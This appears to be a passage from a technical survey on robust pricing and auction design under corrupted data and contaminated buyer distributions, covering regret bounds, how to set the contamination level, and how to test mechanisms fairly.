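A seller can also receive corrupted data while she is still learning what to charge. Suppose she sells to T buyers in sequence, who all have the same unknown value v* between 0 and 1. After posting each price, she sees only whether the buyer accepted. An adversary can falsify this feedback for up to C buyers, although her actual revenue still depends on v*. Her regret is Tv* minus that revenue.

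Without false feedback, a well-designed search keeps regret to order log log T, which hardly grows with T. But one false answer can make an ordinary binary search fail. If v* is 0.7 and the feedback wrongly shows a refusal at 0.5, the search never tries a price above 0.5 again, and the seller loses at least 0.2 in every later round.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adds two safeguards to binary search. Before halving an interval, the seller tests both ends of it. A refusal at the lower end or a sale at the upper end contradicts the assumption that v* lies between them, so she goes back to the previous, larger interval. Each step without false answers brings her one step closer to the right final interval, and each false answer sets her back by at most one. When the interval is no longer than 1/T, she tests its ends until they have passed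 C+1 times. A wrong interval needs at least one false answer each time it passes, so it cannot pass C+1 times. She then charges the lower end in every remaining round.

This limits regret to order C + log T if the seller knows C. The best earlier bound was of order C log log T, so the loss per corrupted round grew with T. Some dependence on C is unavoidable, at least for a seller who doesn't randomise. Suppose v* is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the adversary makes the first C rounds look the same in both cases. Any price the seller sets in those rounds then loses a substantial amount in at least one of the two cases.

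Dividing by T gives a loss per buyer of order C/T + (log T)/T. C/T is the share of corrupted rounds, so this matches the εM bound apart from a constant factor and a learning cost that shrinks to zero as T grows. But the constant is not small. Adding up the steps of the proof gives a bound of 19C + 5 log₂T + 3 on the total loss. With a million buyers and 1,000 false answers, the bound is about 19,100, so corrupting 0.1% of rounds can cost up to 0.019 per buyer.

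A seller who does not know C cannot tell when an interval has passed enough tests. Testing the upper end loses a sale if the interval is right. Kalupahana and colleagues have her test it at random, less and less often as the interval keeps passing. Regret is then of order C + log²T with high probability. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) proves that the extra factor of log T is necessary for regret linear in C with probability at least 1−1/T.

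Castiglioni and Stradi also allow the value to differ from sale to sale, as a weighted sum of d observable features of the item with unknown weights. If the seller knows C, regret is of order Cd + d² log T. Suppose first that she also learns whether each price was close to the buyer's value. She splits her evidence into 2C+1 separate sets and calculates a range for the next value from each. At most C sets can contain a false answer. She charges the (C+1)th highest of the ranges' lower ends. This price is not above the value, because at least one set without false answers has a lower end at least as high. It is also not far below the value, because at least one such set has a lower end no higher than the price. If she learns only whether each item sold, she needs more sets, because her evidence then also includes some prices that were far from the value.

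### Corrupted records followed by a change in buyers

A seller may face both errors at once. Suppose a share α of her records is false, she uses the mechanism that is best for those records, and contamination at level ε then changes the population. If payoffs lie between 0 and M, combining the two earlier bounds limits her loss to

(1−ε)αM/(1−α) + εM.

With 5% false records and 10% unexpected buyers, this is about 0.147M. But guarding against one error can make the other worse. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) points out that some methods of preparing for a later shift give extra weight to extreme records, which may be the false ones.

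Li and colleagues study this combination for prediction problems. An adversary inspects the clean data and replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary values. The distribution may later shift by a limited earth mover's distance from the clean distribution. Li and colleagues use robust statistics to estimate the properties of the clean data that they need, and plan for the later shift separately, whereas some earlier methods covered both errors with a single, larger ambiguity set around the corrupted data. Their problem reduces to learning from corrupted data if there is no shift, and to ordinary planning for a shift if there is no corruption.

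The method finds a solution whose worst-case loss is within order √ε of the best possible. This guarantee requires that the clean data have a bounded spread, and that the loss be convex in the prediction and never change abruptly. Revenue from a posted price violates the last condition because it drops to zero as soon as the price exceeds the buyer's value.

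## How should the contamination level be set, and what can the test miss?

A seller who learns that a robust mechanism starts to outperform hers at 32% contamination still has to decide whether 32% is a lot. The contamination level ε doesn't shrink as she collects more data, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll.

Suppose her estimate puts probability 1/n on each of the n values in her records, while true values are spread continuously. The true distribution gives each recorded value probability zero, but a mixture with weight 1−ε on her estimate gives it at least (1−ε)/n. The mixture can therefore match the true distribution only if ε = 1, however many records she has. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and uses the list of records only to approximate averages. Ordinary sampling error does shrink as she adds records. With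 1,000 records, the recorded share of buyers who would accept a price is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share, for all prices at once, with 95% confidence.

Sorting the records into brackets helps only partly. If true values are uniform and she sorts 1,000 records into ten equal brackets, luck alone puts about 115 records in the fullest bracket instead of 100, which gives an ε of about 13%. With 100 brackets, ε is almost 50%. With ten brackets and 100,000 records, ε is about 1.5%. Any ε she measures contains some noise, and the amount depends on how finely she sorts.

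### The smallest level that fits

If the estimate has density f and the true distribution has density p, a mixture requires p(v) ≥ (1−ε)f(v) at every value v. The weight on the estimate can therefore be no larger than the lowest ratio of the two densities, and the smallest admissible contamination level is

ε = 1 − min p(v)/f(v),

where the minimum is over the values that the estimate considers possible.

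For example, suppose the estimate is the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6v(1−v), and true values are uniform. The ratio of the true density to the estimated density, 1/(6v(1−v)), is lowest at v = 1/2, where it is 2/3, so ε is 1/3. Subtracting two thirds of the estimated density from the true density and rescaling gives the contaminating density, 3(1−2v)², which is zero in the middle and highest at 0 and 1. If instead the estimate is uniform and the truth is Beta(2,2), the ratio is zero at both ends of the range, so ε is 1.

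A large ε does not prove that the error is costly, since the revenue loss is small in both cases. The seller with the Beta estimate charges 0.4215 and loses 2.5% of the best attainable revenue. The seller with the uniform estimate charges 0.50 and loses 3.8%.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) credits the density-ratio formula to Blanchard and colleagues (2010). *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) explains that one can estimate only the smallest contamination level consistent with the data unless one assumes something about the contaminant. If ε is 40% but half of the contaminating buyers follow F, the formula gives 20%. This ambiguity doesn't affect the seller's revenue, because both descriptions give the same true distribution.

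The formula requires data from the true distribution, which she gets only after the buyers have changed. Her old records all came from the old population, so she cannot use them to identify the level of later contamination, as Chen and colleagues stress.

Even with new data, some methods miss the most harmful buyers. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) estimates ε together with the model. One version compares the model's average density at the observed values with the average expected if the model were right. If the observed average is 10% lower, the estimate of ε is 10%. This works well when the contaminating values lie where the model's density is low. For the seller with the Beta estimate, it would correctly measure the size of a group of buyers with values of 0 and 1. But if 10% of buyers had a value of 0.42, just below her price, the estimate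 of ε would be zero because 0.42 is near the peak of the density.

Contamination inside the old records is a harder problem. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that no amount of data can reveal ε when a share 1−ε of the noise is normal and the rest is arbitrary. Not knowing ε also makes other estimates much less precise. With n records, a confidence interval for the centre of a normal distribution ordinarily shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) constructs the best interval that remains valid when ε is unknown, and on clean data it shrinks only like 1/√(log n). Leaving constants aside, it would take about e^100 records to match the precision of 100 records known to be clean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) attributes this loss of precision to guarding against outliers that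 may not exist. A seller who can defend even a rough upper limit on ε is therefore much better off than one who hopes to estimate it.

### Choosing a level

A researcher comparing mechanisms can avoid choosing a single contamination level by reporting results for every ε from 0 to 1, along with the break-even level. Wang and colleagues raise ε in steps of 0.1, although only the benchmark has to be computed at the intermediate values.

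The reader must then judge whether the break-even level is plausible, which rarely requires a precise ε. In the earlier example with values between 0.2 and 1.2, the cautious seller switches prices at 44% contamination. If she is sure that the true level is below 30%, she keeps the same price whether it is 5% or 25%.

Past errors are probably the best guide to the likely level. Suppose a seller compares last year's estimate with the buyers who actually came:

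| Bracket | Estimated share | Actual share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low values | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |
| Middle values | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |
| High values | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Top values | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |

The lowest ratio is 0.90, so ε was 10%. Subtracting 90% of the estimate from the actual shares also reveals the contaminant, which had 70% of its buyers in the high bracket and 30% in the top one. This gives her an evidence-based B as well as an ε. If she has ten such comparisons and next year is no different in kind, there is a 1 in 11 chance that next year's ε will be higher than all of them. That estimate no longer holds if something new happens, such as a competitor entering the market.

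She should allow for noise when she makes these comparisons. Chen and colleagues give a diagnostic that does this when comparing a fitted model with held-out records. If the model puts 40% of buyers below some value and only 300 of 1,000 held-out records are there, the raw ratio implies an ε of at least 25%. Allowing for sampling error lowers that bound to 13%, at 95% confidence. The diagnostic measures how well the model fits the old population, so it cannot show whether the model fits new buyers.

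### Calibrating the set instead

For a decision-maker who minimises a loss, the worst-case formula puts weight ε on the largest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, the result is infinite for every decision and every ε above zero, so the formula cannot rank decisions. A seller who maximises revenue avoids this problem because revenue cannot fall below zero, but a seller who minimises regret still faces it if values are unbounded.

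Chen and colleagues consider a shop that must order stock before it knows demand, at a cost of 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit it is short. A common workaround replaces the largest possible loss with the largest loss among simulated scenarios. Whatever the shop orders, that simulated loss is at least 24/11 times the gap between the highest and lowest simulated demand for any one product. The gap keeps growing as the analyst adds scenarios, so the result depends on how many scenarios the analyst runs.

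Another workaround keeps each quantity within three standard deviations of its mean. This can exclude every outcome that occurs. Suppose that in each period one of ten quantities, chosen at random, equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are zero. Three standard deviations is about 0.95, so the nonzero quantity always falls outside its allowed range.

Their own method learns a bounded region from the data:

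1. Split the records in two. Use one half to define a score for how unusual an outcome is, such as its distance from the mean after adjusting for the spread and correlation of the data.
2. Use the other half to find a cutoff. To be 95% confident that the region holds at least 95% of the distribution, with 1,000 records in this half, choose the score that 99.3% of them do not exceed. The extra 4.3 points cover sampling error.
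3. Choose the decision that minimises (1−ε) times the average loss plus ε times the largest loss, with both calculated inside the region.
4. Bound the loss outside the region separately, by assuming that large losses are not too common.

The allowance in the last step can be large. In one version of the bound, it is 22% of the root-mean-square loss if 5% of outcomes may fall outside the region. Errors inside the region also accumulate. If the estimate is 5% off and contamination later accounts for 10% of cases, the total error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. But a user cannot calculate the bound in advance, because it depends on the unknown level of later contamination.

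The procedure calibrates the region but leaves the user to choose ε. In two of their three experiments, Chen and colleagues choose it by validation, trying several levels on held-out data. In the stock problem, they report results for a range of levels. The shop sells five products with heavy-tailed demand, and a sudden surge affects 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases. The method gives a better combination of average cost and variability than four alternatives when there are surges, but it is too cautious at high ε when there are none.

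In another experiment, the method uses data on house prices in eastern California to predict prices in the west. Its average error is about $107,000, against $123,000 for the best competing method and $127,000 for one that ignores robustness. The error varies more between repetitions than the competitors' errors do, but the gap is still about twice that variation. The last experiment tests how accurately the method classifies online comments in the worst of 16 groups. Its accuracy is 52%, about the same as random guessing, against 46% for the best alternative.

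These results are respectable for forecasting and stocking, but none of the experiments involves participants who might lie. The method also needs at least 738 records in the second half alone to certify 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence, and a government that rarely holds auctions will not have that many.

### A crossing is easy to arrange

Plots of contamination tests usually show the nominal mechanism ahead at low ε and the robust one ahead at high ε. This crossing follows from the choice of B. The nominal mechanism is best at ε = 0 by definition, so the two lines have to cross if the robust mechanism earns more under B. Bayrak and Bichler use the worst-case distribution itself as the contaminant, which guarantees a crossing, so only its location, at 32% for their better mechanism, is informative.

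The location also depends on B. The following figures compare the price of 1/2 with Bergemann and Schlag's random price, when the estimate is uniform:

| Buyers in B | Price 1/2 earns | Random price earns | Break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have value 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 29% |
| All have value 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.332 | None |
| All have value 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.532 | 61% |
| All have value 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 28% |
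| Half have value 0, half 1 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 43% |

A tester who is free to pick B can nearly always choose which mechanism the test favors. Since the nominal mechanism earns more on average under F, it must earn more at some values, and a B concentrated there keeps it ahead at every ε. If the robust mechanism earns more at any value, a B concentrated on that value puts it ahead once ε is large enough.

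The usual remedy is to test several contaminants, including some that should suit the nominal mechanism. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues tested three for costly verification, and their range-based mechanism showed no gain under one of them. Because payoffs are averages, testing three contaminants also determines the payoffs for every mixture of the three, but not for a fourth kind of buyer.

When prices are compared by average revenue, one calculation bounds the break-even contamination level for every contaminant B. The random price earns 0.050 less than the nominal price under the estimated distribution, and no buyer pays more than 0.132 extra under the random price. The break-even level is therefore at least 0.050/(0.050 + 0.132), or about 28%. A seller who is confident that contamination is below 28% can keep her price of 1/2 without guessing who the unexpected buyers might be.

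### One direction, two bidders and a grid

The horizontal axis of such a plot measures error in only one direction, from F towards B. If every buyer's value is 1% lower than estimated, the seller may lose all her sales, and there may be no ε below 1 that represents this error. A tester can add a separate run with all values shifted slightly. Theorems on total variation or earth mover's distance cover more errors than any list of runs, but their bounds are often too loose to choose between two mechanisms.

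Wang and colleagues test two bidders, with ρ at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Results at two values of ρ are enough to calculate a fixed mechanism's revenue at all the others, including −1 and +1, because each probability in B^ρ is a linear function of ρ and so the revenue is too. The benchmark is not linear in ρ, so revenue as a share of the benchmark must be recalculated for each value. With three or more bidders, two results are not enough, because ρ no longer determines the whole distribution.

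The small number of bidders is the more serious limitation, and it comes mainly from the benchmark. A grid in steps of 0.01 has about 10,000 combinations of values for two bidders, a million for three and 10 billion for five. Wang and colleagues have formulas for both their nominal and their robust mechanism with any number of bidders, so a tester could simulate the two directly. Dupačová's upper bound could replace the benchmark, since it requires only the best payoffs under F and under B. Each mechanism's score would then be a lower bound on its true share.

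The grid also biases the scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation favours the benchmark, so the nominal mechanism may score below 100% even at ε = 0. For example, the best price for a single buyer with a Beta(2,2) value is 0.4215. If the grid rounds every value up to the next 0.01, no value lies between 0.42 and 0.43, so an informed seller on the grid can charge 0.43 and sell just as often. The nominal price then scores only 98%, although the estimate is exactly right.

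Break-even levels avoid this bias if the tester calculates both payoffs without a grid, because the benchmark cancels out. Calculating the payoffs this way does not help when the nominal mechanism itself was computed on a grid. This happened in the verification experiment, where rounding decided which agent the nominal designer favoured.

### What an average hides

Two mechanisms with the same average revenue can carry very different risks. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the 75th percentile of regret, the level that regret exceeds in a quarter of cases. This is an improvement, but the verdict can depend on how one calculates the percentile. For the uniform seller with no contamination at all:

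| Measure of regret | Price 1/2 | Random price |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 75th percentile, averaging over the random price | 0.375 | 0.368 |
| 75th percentile, counting the price actually drawn | 0.375 | 0.434 |

The middle row makes the random price look slightly safer than the fixed one because it leaves out the risk from which price is drawn. A seller of thousands of items can reasonably ignore that risk, but it matters to a government selling one licence. Wang and colleagues' regret formula averages over the draw whenever the item is indivisible.

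A mechanism can also satisfy a rule on average but break it in individual auctions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an equity requirement obliges the seller to give a favoured group at least a quarter as much of the item as everyone else gets, in every auction. One of the mechanisms they compare meets this requirement only on average. Its revenue can exceed 100% of the benchmark, but under the estimated distribution it violates the requirement more than 40% of the time.

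A theorem can support the simulations where they cover too few cases. Wang and colleagues designed a robust mechanism that meets the equity requirement in every auction, and they prove that when all bidders have the same range of values, its maximum regret is less than 1.31 times the lowest achievable maximum, however strong the requirement. This holds for every distribution and any number of bidders, which no set of simulations could establish. But the bound concerns only the worst case, so a seller can't use it to determine which mechanism will earn more if 10% of her buyers are not the kind she expected.

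### A procedure for a sound test

1. Measure ε in past periods by comparing old estimates with what followed, using coarse brackets and allowing for sampling noise.
2. Calculate the lowest break-even level that any contaminant could produce. If it is well above the past levels of ε, keep the nominal mechanism, unless risk matters as well as average revenue.
3. Otherwise, choose several contaminants before looking at any payoffs. Include the one that past errors suggest, one that should favour the nominal mechanism and, with several bidders, both positive and negative correlation.
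4. Calculate each mechanism's payoff under F and under each contaminant, and report every break-even level, including the cases without one. If a grid is unavoidable, refine it until the ranking stops changing.
5. Add a run in which all values shift by a small amount.
6. Report the worst-case payoff, a high percentile of regret that counts any random draws, and how often each mechanism breaks a constraint.
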